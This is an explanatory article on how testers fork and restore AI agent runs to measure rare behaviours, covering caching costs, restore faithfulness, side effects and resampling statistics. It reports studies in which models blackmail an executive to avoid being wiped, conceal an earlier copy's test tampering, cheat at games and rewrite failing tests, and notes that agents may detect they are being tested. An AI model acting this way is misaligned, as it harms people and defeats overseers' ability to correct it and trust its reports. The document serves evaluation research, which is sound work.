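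Testers who edit the history to find out what causes a behaviour deliberately break the match with the cached prefix. Editing late in the prefix is cheaper because the server can reuse what comes before the edit, but only up to a breakpoint, a position where an earlier request stored the cache. OpenAI recommends adding a breakpoint after each tool result for agents whose users often fork conversations. In its example of such an agent, more than 90% of input tokens came from the cache.

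Anthropic's five-minute cache lifetime runs from the start of a request, not the end of the reply, and each use renews it at no charge. If one fork spends ten minutes running a test suite, the other forks may keep the shared prefix in the cache by using it, but the cache for that fork's own messages will expire. If the fork has added many messages, its next call could also miss the shared prefix, because Anthropic's system searches back only 20 positions from each breakpoint for a stored match. The tester can prevent that by setting a breakpoint where the forks split.

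Starting all the forks at once also raises the cost, because Anthropic makes a cache entry available only once the first response begins. Sixteen simultaneous first calls on Opus 5.5 would each write the prefix, costing $8 in total. Sending one call first and the rest once its response begins would cost $0.80. Claude Code does something similar for groups of agents with the same prefix, holding back all but the first for up to five seconds. Both companies also let developers fill the cache in advance with a request that generates no output.

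Even then, a discount isn't certain. OpenAI keeps cached prefixes on individual machines, and traffic above 15 requests per minute can overflow to machines that don't have the prefix. Forty forks that each make one call per minute would be well above that rate.

### Leaders, followers and a full cache

Testers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware don't pay by the token, but they have a fixed amount of memory for the cache. Wang, Kassem and Barker (2026), in *When, Which, and What to Fork*, studied many copies of a coding agent working on the same bug and sharing one server. As the agents work, their histories grow and fill the cache. Requests then wait in a queue or are evicted from memory, which slows the whole group. With 64 agents live at a time, a batch of 128 attempts took about ten hours, and 25% of the attempts fixed the bug. Halving the number of live agents halved the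 time and raised the success rate to 49%.

Forking is a large part of Wang and colleagues' method, though their goal was to fix bugs faster, not to study behaviour. Some agents, called leaders, start from the beginning of the task. A leader saves its first checkpoint when it runs a program or test at its third step or later and sees a clear failure, such as an error message. It saves one more if it gets twice as far. When leaders finish and free up space, other agents, called followers, start from the checkpoint with the most completed steps. At most two followers can use the same checkpoint.

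A checkpoint contains the transcript, the number of steps taken and a Docker image of the sandbox's files, but no running processes or KV cache. A follower starts a new container from the image and sends the transcript to the model as an ordinary request. The request is quick if the server still has the leader's cache; otherwise, the model processes the transcript again. Inherited steps count towards a limit of 150, so a follower that inherits 60 has 90 left.

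Wang and colleagues estimate how many agents can be live at once as

K* = ⌊B(1 − η) / L⌋,

where B is the number of tokens the cache can hold, L is the length of a typical agent's history, η is the share of the cache to keep free for growth, and the brackets mean rounding down. Their cache held 563,712 tokens, a typical history was 17,894 tokens, and they kept 15% free. This gives 26.8, so they predicted 26 agents.

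The formula counts every agent's history separately, but many more agents can fit if they are forked from one long prefix. The same cache would hold only four agents with separate 105,000-token histories. If those agents shared their first 100,000 tokens, the cache would store that prefix once and need only 5,000 more tokens per agent, so it would hold 75. Speed might then limit the number of agents before memory does.

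The main experiments used 64 attempts at one bug in Django, a web framework. The table shows averages over ten batches for each setting. In the fresh-start batches, every attempt began from the original task, while the forked batches used leaders and followers.

| Live agents | Fresh starts (minutes) | Forked (minutes) | Fresh starts that fixed the bug | Forked attempts that fixed the bug |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
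| 32 | 146 | 103 | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| 26 | 91 | 73 | 49.2% | 53.4% |
| 16 | 103 | 96 | 54.7% | 48.8% |

With fresh starts, 26 live agents was the fastest of the settings tested, as the formula predicted. Even at this tuned setting, forking finished 20% sooner than fresh starts, with a similar success rate.

It is less clear how much of the 20% came from inheriting the leaders' work, because the method also delays the followers, and delay alone can reduce the load on the server. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues took five batches in which followers had started from randomly chosen checkpoints and repeated them with followers that started from scratch at the same times. The batches with checkpoints averaged 105 minutes and those without averaged 126, but with five batches of each kind and wide variation among them, the difference could be chance. The comparison also didn't test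 the main method, whose checkpoints held a median of 54% of the leader's run, compared with 29% for the randomly chosen ones.

There is less evidence from other bugs, as most were tested with a single batch of each kind. Forking was faster on 11 of the 13 further tasks, but its success rate was lower on six of the 13, the same on six and higher on one. A variant of the method brought no consistent benefit with batches of only 16 agents, which didn't strain the cache.

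Forking too late can make the forks less likely to succeed. When followers started halfway through a leader's run, 47% fixed the bug. That fell to 28% when they started three quarters of the way through and 12% when they started near the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to followers having fewer steps left to explore. But late followers also inherit more of the leader's decisions, so some may have failed because they were finishing a bad plan, and the test can't separate the two explanations. If most forks from the coding agent's $90 mark failed, a tester couldn't tell which explanation was right either.

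With 32 live agents, only 17% of followers submitted exactly the patch in their checkpoint. Forked and fresh batches produced almost the same number of different successful patches, averaging 10.2 and 10.3 respectively. Followers fixed the bug 53% of the time when their leader later succeeded and 48% when it failed, so the leader's eventual result only weakly predicted theirs.

Wang and colleagues say that shared prefixes may still make attempts less varied, and they leave the effect to future work. Someone who wants one working patch may not mind, because a single success among 64 attempts is enough. The effect matters more to a tester who is estimating how often something happens, and a count of distinct patches on one bug can't show how much information the tester loses when attempts share a prefix.

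## When a restored copy is not the same state

A tester who restores the coding agent's $90 snapshot expects the agent to carry on as it would have without the interruption. A fork is faithful if this is true, which means that its continuations have the same distribution as those of the uninterrupted run. If s is the state of the run at the snapshot and c is any possible continuation, a faithful fork satisfies

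P(c | restored copy of s) = P(c | uninterrupted run at s).

A faithful fork can end differently from the original run because the definition is about probabilities. For example, the original run might fix the bug while a faithful fork rewrites the failing test.

The state s has to include everything that affects the rest of the run: the conversation, the sandbox, the remaining budget, the model and any outside services. It should not include random numbers that the run hasn't drawn yet. If 40 forks use copies of the same random number generator, they can all draw the number the original run would have drawn, and the tester sees one draw repeated 40 times. The forks also must not affect each other.

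Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe what a restore really produces. A snapshot saves some parts of the system, such as the conversation or the files. After a restore at a later time t, the agent continues from a combination of

(saved parts as they were, unsaved parts as they happen to be, outside world at time t).

The pieces of a restored copy may never have existed together in any real run. Even restoring a snapshot of everything inside the system leaves the outside world in its current state. Wu, Li and colleagues tested five systems on 347 recorded tasks and found that such failures were common, though the type of failure depended on what each system saves.

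### State that the snapshot missed

In one example, a coding agent must remove malware from a repository before releasing it. The agent deletes the malicious code, scans the repository and records a clean result. Someone then restores the files from before the cleanup but keeps the later conversation. The agent's history still shows a clean scan, so it releases the repository with the malware in it. In a test this would look like carelessness, although the agent acted sensibly on the information it had. It is easy to restore only the files by mistake in Cline, a coding agent that lets users restore the files, the conversation or both.

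A restored copy can also differ from the original because the snapshot excluded some files. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, leaves files over 10 MB out of its snapshots. If the coding agent had built a 12 MB test database, a fork from such a snapshot would lack it.

Some omissions cause an obvious error. According to CRIU's documentation, restoring a process dump into a fresh container fails because the dump refers to files that aren't there. A missing background process can be harder to notice. Suppose the coding agent had started a program that rebuilds the website whenever a file changes. In a fork without that program, the agent would fix the bug, reload the page, see the old version and perhaps conclude that its fix was wrong.

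A tester can catch some of these failures before the model does anything. Dokme and colleagues checked each restored copy against the original run's tool outputs, database values and state hashes (short fingerprints of the data). In one of their three environments, they excluded 15 candidate snapshots that failed to restore correctly. But such a check covers only what the tester thought to compare, so it would not detect that the rebuilding program was absent unless the tester had also listed the running processes.

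### Emails, payments and remote databases

Restoring a sandbox doesn't undo emails the coding agent has already sent. If the mail server is real and the agent emails a customer about a bug in 12 of 40 continuations, customers get 12 emails about that bug.

*ACRFence* (2026) reports an experiment with a coding agent that had a built-in restore feature. The agent repeated an action that had already taken effect outside the restored environment in all 10 trials with a restore, and in none of the 10 trials without one. Services often prevent duplicates by ignoring a second request with the same reference number, but this doesn't help here because the agent writes its request anew after a restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state for long periods, notes that the new request usually differs slightly, so the service treats it as a separate one. Only 27 of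 the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back.

Forks can also go wrong just by reading data outside the snapshot. Suppose the original run deleted 200 records from a remote database after the snapshot. In each fork, the conversation shows that the records exist, but the agent's queries no longer find them. If the forks share the database, one fork's changes will also cause similar mismatches in the others.

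The simplest remedy is to put the services inside the sandbox. A test mail server can store messages without sending them, and a local database can be part of the snapshot. The tester has to simulate people. Dokme and colleagues had a simulated user reply live to each new continuation instead of reusing recorded replies, which might not have fitted what the agent now said. Simulations can still be unrealistic, as Anthropic noted in its incident study.

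### Planarian: undoing and branching remote changes

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the sandbox's processes and files and also tracks the changes the agent makes to remote services. It routes the agent's requests through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. Before a request changes a database, the proxy saves the affected rows. It then makes the change and records the resulting rows. All three steps are one transaction, so they succeed or fail together.

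To go back to a snapshot, Planarian stops the sandbox, undoes the database changes in reverse order and then restores the files and processes. The prototype supports only databases and rejects any request it can't undo. On 50 database tasks, saving after each request and then rolling everything back added 3% to the total time.

Undoing changes works when a single run returns to an earlier state, but not when several forks run at once. If fork A undid its changes while fork B was using the same table, B's data would change for no apparent reason. Planarian therefore blocks forks from using any service that can only undo changes. Forks can keep using a service that can branch its own data, as the databases Neon and Dolt can.

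Blocking access to a shared database stops forks from interfering with each other, but a fork whose database tool has stopped working no longer matches the saved state. If the database doesn't support branching, a tester could give each fork its own copy, or run the forks one at a time and undo each fork's changes before starting the next.

Planarian takes snapshots only between tool calls. It waits for running commands and requests to finish, blocks new ones, and freezes the sandbox until it has saved the local and remote parts. It can't freeze the remote service, so it guarantees a consistent snapshot only if nobody else changes the data the agent uses. A service might accept a request and finish the work later, for example by placing an email in a queue, and a snapshot between tool calls could miss that unfinished work.

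Guo, Chen and colleagues built Planarian to help agents succeed, so after a rollback it keeps the later conversation and supplies notes on earlier attempts. In a Mario game, the agent scored 15 times as much with Planarian as without it. But in a test, the agent in each fork should have only the information it had at the snapshot, so a tester would need to remove the later conversation and the notes.

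### What a fork is still allowed to do

Permissions complicate forks because an agent may have used one after saving the snapshot. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a snapshot, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the snapshot to consider supplier L. The restored state has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent might request approval again or pay L as well.

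Their solution is a checker with a record that the agent can't edit and that a restore doesn't erase. The record contains

- the structure of the task and the results it still requires
- which calls refer to the same real action, such as "approve this purchase"
- which actions the system has already authorised, and how far each call has got
- which rules apply to a call that overlaps with the fork or restore.

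The checker lists every way the task could finish within the policy. It then removes any that could reach a point where a required result can no longer be achieved within the policy. If none remain, it rejects the fork or restore and produces a proof that no safe way exists. Otherwise, the agent may use any of the remaining ways, but no others. In the laptop example, a restored request for approval reuses the approval the school already gave.

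Plans that are each safe alone can conflict when a workflow has to keep them all available, so checking each one separately isn't enough. Suppose a company allows its agent to get approval and then release software, or in an emergency to release it and then file a report. If the agent releases first, the normal plan can finish only by getting approval afterward, which the policy forbids. If the checker blocks the release until there is approval, the emergency plan becomes impossible. The checker therefore rejects the combination.

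Zheng and colleagues verified the checker's core in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The result holds only if there is a written policy and every tool call goes through the checker. That seems practical for purchasing but much harder for an agent that can run any command. A safe fork may still not reflect what would happen in a real run. For example, if every fork reuses the school's approval, the tester never finds out what the agent does when the school refuses.

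*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) sets simpler rules in a system that manages agents somewhat as an operating system manages programs. Each fork gets new process identities. The system discards any action the model had chosen but not yet carried out. It also checks the saved permissions against the current ones and drops any that have expired, have been withdrawn or allowed only a limited number of uses. It does not reverse effects outside the system.

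Discarding the pending action helps the tester because the model has to choose again, and the test is often about that choice. Dropping permissions is less helpful. If the coding agent at the $90 mark had a one-time permission to publish the website, the original run could use it but the forks could not. When the forks work with test services, the tester can give each fork its own equivalent permission.

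### Random numbers and identities that forks share

A snapshot of memory also copies things that are supposed to be unique. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes how this became a problem for cloud services, which start programs faster by copying a small virtual machine that has already loaded their code. The documentation for Firecracker, a program that runs such machines, lists identifiers, random numbers and their seeds, and cryptographic tokens among the things copies may share. A tester who forks a run resumes the same state more than once, which Firecracker's developers consider insecure without a reliable way to make these things unique again.

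Suppose the coding agent's web server creates login tokens with a random number generator whose state is in memory. All 40 forks will create the same first token. If they store their logins in one shared database, one fork's login may overwrite another's. The FOSDEM conference talk *#snapsafety* describes a similar case in which two copied machines join a network with the same network settings.

Shared randomness can mislead a tester even when nothing breaks. Suppose one of the project's tests fails half the time, depending on a number from the copied generator. Its next run will have the same result in every fork, so the tester may conclude that the test always passes or always fails.

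The model's choices still vary between forks, because the server samples its tokens outside the sandbox. But some model providers let the harness supply a seed, and restoring the same seed in every fork could make the continuations nearly identical. Dokme and colleagues gave each repeated run of GPT-5.4-mini a different seed, although the provider promises only to make its best effort to follow the seed.

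Part of the remedy is to notify the copied machine that it has been restored. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit random number that changes whenever a virtual machine starts from a snapshot or is copied from another. Linux can use that change to reseed its random number generator, but other programs have to respond themselves. Chalios's *docs*, an addition to Firecracker's documentation, describes VMClock, a newer device that programs can watch for the same purpose. Even with VMClock, identifiers, stored random numbers and tokens already in memory stay the same in every copy.

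AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises developers to create unique values only after a copy starts, or to reset them with code that runs at that point. It also recommends random number generators that get their randomness from the operating system. The coding agent's half-finished website probably won't be built this way, so the tester may have to write the reset code. If that code resets too much, it could log the agent out, and every fork would then begin with a problem that the original run didn't have.

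These notices also cover only copies of whole virtual machines. DeltaBox makes its copies inside one machine, so the machine's number should not change, and the tester would need another way to reseed each fork.

### Clocks, models and servers that change

Firecracker restores a machine with its clock at the time of the snapshot, so if the tester takes the snapshot on Monday and restores it on Thursday, the clock still shows Monday. A login that lasts one day then looks valid inside the sandbox, but a remote service will reject it. Firecracker's documentation recommends updating the clock after a restore. But then the logs jump by three days between one line and the next, and the login has expired inside the sandbox too. Neither happens in the uninterrupted run, where only a few seconds pass at that point.

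If every service is inside the sandbox, keeping the snapshot's time is probably better because all the clocks match. If the agent uses outside services, the tester needs the current time and fresh logins. The tester may also have to reopen network connections, since Firecracker doesn't guarantee that they survive a restore.

The model can change too. Providers offer some models under a dated name, which refers to one version, and others under an alias, which can later refer to a newer one. A tester who calls an alias and waits a month before forking may give one model's history to another. Dokme and colleagues used a dated name for GPT-5.4-mini but an alias for GPT-6.1-sol. They recorded the model name the provider returned with every call, which would reveal a change of name but not an unannounced change under the same name. Testers who run open-weight models can avoid this by keeping the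 weights and the serving software fixed.

An unchanged model can give slightly different numerical results on a busy server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Serving software may use a different order when it processes more requests together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the server picks, and the rest of the continuation may differ. With ordinary random sampling, the effect on a measured rate is probably small. It matters more when the tester always takes the most likely token and expects identical output.

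### Comparing restored runs with uninterrupted ones

A tester can check faithfulness directly, but one state isn't enough, because each state has only one uninterrupted continuation. The tester needs snapshots from many full runs. In each run, the tester takes a snapshot at the chosen point, lets the run continue to its end, and separately restores the snapshot and runs a fork from it. For run i, let U_i be 1 if the behaviour appears in the uninterrupted continuation and 0 if it doesn't, and let R_i be the same for the fork. The average difference over n runs is

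D = (1/n) Σ (R_i − U_i).

If the forks are faithful, D should be close to zero.

The tester has to choose the snapshot points by a rule that ignores how the runs ended. If the tester picks only runs in which the agent went on to rewrite the test, the rewrite rate for the uninterrupted runs is 100% by construction, and even perfectly faithful forks will have a lower rate.

This check needs many runs. If the behaviour has a 30% chance of appearing from every state, 50 pairs give a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and 200 pairs give about 9. Running four forks for each of 50 full runs reduces the 18-point margin to about 14. At $100 per full run, 50 would cost $5,000, so it makes sense to run the check on a cheaper task that uses the same sandbox and harness.

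Small early differences are easier to detect than a change in a final outcome. The tester can compare how often the first few commands return an error, or how many steps the agent spends restarting programs. The tester can also rerun the commands from the original continuation in the restored copy and compare the results, without any model calls. Some differences won't mean the restore was faulty. Dokme and colleagues note that a command that depends on the network can give a different result on replay.

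Taking a snapshot can also affect the run it was taken from. When Guo, Chen and colleagues saved a game after every step but didn't let the agent go back, it scored higher than an agent playing without snapshots. They included this comparison because snapshots can alter the timing of a game's frames. A tester whose task depends on timing should include some full runs without snapshots. All the runs being compared should use the same model version and take place during the same period, so that a change by the provider isn't mistaken for an effect of restoring.

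The comparison can also show whether the agent notices the restore. A gap in the logs is one clue, and CRIU's *What can change after C/R* lists others that an agent could find with ordinary commands, including changed process start times and usage counters. Models can pick up on hints about their surroundings, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's edited transcripts. The evaluations of DeltaBox and Planarian measured speed and task results, so they don't show whether a restored clock or process has any such effect. A tester can search both sets of continuations for remarks about missing time, a reset or a test, and check whether these are more common in the forks.

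## What a set of forked runs measures

The coding agent's 30% rewrite rate at the $90 mark applies only to that snapshot. The agent's overall rate could be very different.

### The rate from one prefix and the overall rate

With the agent and the remaining budget fixed, and Y = 1 meaning that the behaviour appears, the value of a prefix h is

p(h) = Pr[Y = 1 | h].

The overall rate is the average of p(h) over all the prefixes the agent might reach, weighted by how often it reaches each one:

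Pr[Y = 1] = Σ_h Pr[h] p(h).

The tester needs a rule for where the prefix ends, such as "after step 50" or "the third time the same test fails". Some runs never reach a third failure, and a rate for all runs has to include them. If 40% of full runs reach a third failure, and the agent then rewrites the test 30% of the time on average, it rewrites the test after a third failure in 12% of all runs.

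The same overall rate can come from very different sets of prefixes. Suppose the agent could reach 100 equally likely prefixes at the $90 mark:

| Risky prefixes out of 100 | Chance of a rewrite from each | Overall rate | Likely result of 40 forks from one random prefix |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5% | About 2 rewrites |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | Usually none, but about 20 one time in 10 |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | Usually none, but 40 one time in 20 |

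One full run from each prefix would produce about five rewrites whether every prefix carries a small risk of a rewrite or five prefixes always lead to one. The developer can distinguish these cases by forking repeatedly from several prefixes. If every prefix carries a small risk, the developer has to watch every run. If five prefixes always lead to a rewrite, something earlier in those runs has already made it inevitable, and the developer can look for it.

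In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues found a large gap between how often a model cheated in full runs and how often it cheated when continuing from part of a cheating run. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 in 15 guesses, with feedback that was wrong 30% of the time. The guessing program's code revealed which file held the number. The model cheated in 6 of 99 full runs. They then kept only the first paragraph of reasoning from one cheating run and sampled the rest again, and the model cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. That paragraph mostly restates the task and its rules, and doesn't mention cheating. Both rates can be right if openings like this one, which would lead to cheating 86% of the time, begin no more than about 7% of runs. If they were more common, the overall rate would be higher than 6%.

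The result also depends on how the tester summarises the forks. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, draws five continuations from each restored state and reports whether at least one succeeds. If each continuation has a 20% chance of success, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time. The 67% is a reasonable measure of what the agent can do with several tries, but p(h) is still 20%.

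### Forking as an experiment

A tester can also restore one snapshot into two groups of forks, change one thing in one group, and compare the outcome rates:

effect = Pr[Y = 1 | h, change] − Pr[Y = 1 | h, no change].

Both groups of forked runs have the same past, so differences in their histories can't explain the result. Such differences can explain a result from full runs. For example, full runs in which the agent read a certain file may contain more rewrites only because the agent reads that file when it is already stuck.

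The comparison also depends on faithful copies. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes paired experiments in a physics simulator, where many levels require two objects to stay in contact for a certain time. The simulator therefore has to restore how long the objects have been touching as well as their positions.

Forks of an agent normally draw new random numbers, so comparing two groups of forks shows how a change shifts the chances of an outcome. Even a perfect comparison doesn't show what would have happened in one particular run. *CG-World* (2026) calls a branch strictly counterfactual only if it changes something in a recorded run while holding the relevant outside factors fixed.

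Some branches change something the agent didn't write. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the state just before a simulated user replies, then gives each branch a different reply. The new reply must be plausible for that user, but it leaves everything the agent has said unchanged. Changing only one thing can be harder when the change is a new ability. *AgentRewind* (2026) starts two agents from identical copies of a failed run and lets only one return to earlier points. That agent also gets an instruction about the ability, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the ability and the instruction.

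A tester who wants to know the effect of the agent's own step has two options. One is to resample it: remove the step, let the agent choose again, and compare with continuations that keep the original step. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, write this as

E[m | A_0, …, A_i] − E[m | A_0, …, A_(i−1)],

where A_i is the agent's i-th action and m is the outcome. The difference shows how much the step changed the outcome compared with what the agent would usually do at that point.

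Instead of resampling a step, a researcher can insert text that the model didn't write, such as "I should not edit the tests." This shows how the agent reacts to finding that sentence in its own history. It doesn't show what happens when the agent has the thought itself, because the agent might never have had it at that point or might have worded it differently. Inserting text is still useful for rare steps. If the agent would write something similar once in 5,000 attempts, finding it by resampling might take too much compute.

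### *Thought Branches*: the blackmail experiment

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) uses both options to study why models blackmail someone in a simulated office. The model plays Alex, a company's AI assistant. At 4:53 pm it reads the company's emails and learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model reasons in writing and then answers the emails, sometimes threatening to expose Kyle unless he cancels the wipe.

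Models in this scenario often write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival," which a reader would naturally take as the reason for the blackmail. Macar and colleagues tested whether such sentences make blackmail more likely.

The researchers used two Qwen models, a Llama Nemotron model and DeepSeek R1, all open-weight reasoning models. For each model, they collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail. They cut each trace before every sentence and sampled 100 continuations from each cut. Another model classified each final response as explicit blackmail, a veiled threat, whistleblowing, deception, a professional appeal or acceptance. The researchers also labelled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

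#### Measuring a sentence's influence

The simplest measure compares the outcomes with the original sentence and after resampling it. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier paper on the same method, points out a problem: the new sentence often means much the same as the old one, so the comparison says little about whether that idea matters. Its measure of counterfactual importance therefore uses only continuations whose new sentence has a different meaning:

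importance(S_i) = D_KL[p(A′ | T_i differs from S_i) ‖ p(A)].

Here S_i is the original sentence, T_i is its replacement, and A and A′ are the outcomes with the original sentence and after resampling. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a)).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

A model can drop an idea in one sentence and return to it three sentences later, so Macar and colleagues added two measures. Resilience is the number of times they had to resample before the idea stopped reappearing. Counterfactual++, a stricter version of importance, uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

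#### Self-preservation sentences

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them completely barely changed the outcomes, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near 50%, a divergence of 0.002 is a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that stated a plan had more influence. The simpler measure had shown roughly equal importance for every kind of sentence, so the result depended on keeping the idea from returning.

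Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly justifications written after the fact. They call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether the models try to preserve themselves. A goal could influence a model even if the model doesn't write it down. The emails about the wipe also stay in the prompt, so the experiment removes the model's statements about survival but not the threat that prompted them.

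#### Edited and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues then tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, considered consequences, suggested an alternative, paused or asked a question. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's other traces. For comparison, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

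The inserted sentences mostly had effects near zero. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 67% of resampled sentences led to a change of plan in the text just after them, compared with 62 to 65% of the others. Resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 11% of cases, compared with 25 to 28% for the others.

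If a researcher typed exactly the words the model had produced, the continuations would have the same distribution, so the resampled sentences must have worked better because of their wording and how well it fitted the context. Some may also have contained more specific ideas than a generic "But I'm not sure", so the experiment doesn't prove that the same idea is always weaker when a researcher supplies it. On mathematics problems, however, 32% of resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9% of handwritten ones.

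#### Influence spread over many sentences

Another experiment kept the reasoning and changed the prompt. A model answered multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The researchers picked 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then moved the first part of each trace to a prompt with no hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the trace, and the rate usually rose gradually. Testing one sentence at a time could miss this influence because each sentence contributes only a little.

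Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is how much computation it takes. Most of their experiments also use specific prompts, so their self-preservation result may not hold outside this blackmail scenario.

### Later work on resampling and inserted text

Singh and colleagues used repeated resampling to study a different kind of deception. DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to making a test too easy, so that nobody could use the results to approve a model for autonomous weapons. The model then had to report whether it had noticed anything suspicious. It concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the researchers repeatedly resampled sentences about the earlier copy until they were gone, this fell to 33.0%, so the stated reason seemed to matter here, unlike in the blackmail case.

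The researchers found changes to the prompt or environment more useful overall than resampling, but these changes could also mislead. In one task, Kimi K2.5 edited a funding email for a company whose technology a government used to monitor an ethnic minority, and it warned the investors in 65% of runs. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered this only to 59%, because stronger reasons for concern hid the country's effect. After the researchers removed several of those reasons, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

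von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted errors, irrelevant text and other changes into the reasoning of nine models, then sampled eight continuations each time. The models usually still reached the right answer. This fits the weak effects of inserted sentences in *Thought Branches*, but the study used only problems that every model had already solved, so recovery was probably easier than on harder ones. Some insertions also made the reasoning more than three times as long. A tester who recorded only the final answer would miss that.

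Inserted text can have a large effect, though. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a robot-control model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers corrupted the instruction, the robot succeeded 11.5% of the time. Inserting the correct reasoning with the same corrupted instruction raised this to 59.3%. The effect of an insertion probably depends on how closely the model follows its written reasoning and whether it has other information to check that reasoning against.

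Telling an agent that something happened can also have a different effect from letting it happen. Kroiz and colleagues had agents play a practice game of tic-tac-toe on a large board before the game that counted. OpenAI's o3 cheated more often after losing the practice game than after winning it. When the researchers only told it the result, the difference mostly disappeared.

### When the fork includes an environment

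In the blackmail experiment, the tester only needed to copy text, because the model wrote its reasoning and emails in a single response and nothing outside the text changed while it wrote. With an agent that uses tools, the tester needs the environment from both before and after the step being studied. If the coding agent deleted a log at step 60, resampling step 60 requires a sandbox that still has the log.

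Kroiz and colleagues extended resampling to whole actions taken with tools. In their game, the agent could cheat or give up points for a hint. They took four of o3's runs and sampled 20 continuations before and after each action. In runs that ended in cheating, the most influential action was an attempt to read the opponent's code. The attempt failed and gave o3 no useful information, but o3 was more likely to cheat afterwards. GPT-5 showed no clear pattern of this kind. The researchers warn that a large jump in the likelihood of cheating in a single run may reflect an unusual sample rather than a general cause.

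An action usually affects the rest of a run through both the agent's record of having done it and the change it made to the environment. Suppose a coding agent restarts the server and then stops looking for a bug. The restart might have fixed the problem, or the agent might only believe that it did. Removing the action from both the history and the sandbox measures the combined effect. Removing it from only one could separate the two effects, but creates a mismatch that the agent might notice. Inserted text can create a mismatch too, so if the tester adds "I have restored the original test", the file should actually contain the original test.

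The tool's result is also part of the step. If a test passes half the time, resampling the step that runs it resamples both the agent's choice and the test's result. To measure the choice alone, the tester has to hold the test's randomness fixed.

Shen and colleagues rebuilt environments by rerunning the recorded commands and checking each output and the changed files. They could reproduce 70 of 94 runs and dropped the other 24, whose commands had printed values that change from one run to the next. Their results therefore apply to runs that are easy to reproduce. As a check, they compared continuations from the start of five runs with ordinary full runs of the same tasks and found no significant difference in success rates.

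Their forks also had only the steps left in the original run's budget, so later forks had fewer, and 31% of continuations ran out. When they gave every fork from ten of the runs the full budget, the step with the largest drop in success moved by more than three places in four of those runs. Whenever that step changed, it moved later, so running out of steps had caused part of the original decline.

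### Picking runs because they ended badly

Macar and colleagues started from traces that ended in blackmail, Shen and colleagues from failed runs, and Singh and colleagues from a run that cheated. Critics can fairly object that such prefixes are unusual. A run that ended badly is more likely to have passed through a risky prefix:

Pr[h | Y = 1] = Pr[h] p(h) / Pr[Y = 1].

If the tester forks only from runs that ended in a rewrite, the average rate across their prefixes will be

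Σ_h Pr[h] p(h)² / Σ_h Pr[h] p(h).

For the three rows of the table above, this gives 5%, 50% and 100%, although the overall rate is 5% in each. Moving the fork later makes the problem worse. If the fork is just before the agent saves its rewritten test, nearly every continuation will include a rewrite, however rare rewrites are in general.

The objection is much weaker if the tester wants to know what caused the behaviour. Both groups of forks share the unusual prefix, so it can't bias the comparison between them. Someone investigating a real incident also has good reason to study that particular run. But the measured effect applies to that prefix, and the same change may have a larger or smaller effect after a different one.

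The small self-preservation effect is more convincing because the traces ended in blackmail, and such traces should contain more than their share of sentences that pushed the model towards it. But if blackmail was already almost certain when the model wrote about survival, no sentence could have raised the chance much further. The blackmail rate just before each sentence would show whether this was the case.

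Examining some successful runs also guards against mistaking a common feature for a cause of failure. Shen and colleagues gave their AI judges ten successful runs without telling them the runs had succeeded, and two of the judges found a supposed mistake in eight of the runs. A tester who had seen only failed runs might have believed those judgments.

To estimate a rate, the tester should choose prefixes by a rule that ignores how the runs ended. Macar and colleagues did this in a separate study of how a model screens résumés. They chose eight prompts on which the model's answers varied, generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and candidate name without selecting for the answer, and sampled one continuation from each sentence. This gave the average effect of common kinds of sentence across many traces. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the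 time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

A tester who has already forked from bad runs can add forks from good ones and weight the two groups by how common they are:

Pr[Y = 1] = Pr[bad] × (average p(h) in bad runs) + Pr[good] × (average p(h) in good runs).

Here "bad" means that the original run showed the behaviour after the fork point. The tester should leave those original endings out of the fork counts, because they are the reason the runs were picked. The weights have to come from full runs, which already estimate the overall rate. The forks add information about whether the risk is spread across many prefixes or concentrated in a few.

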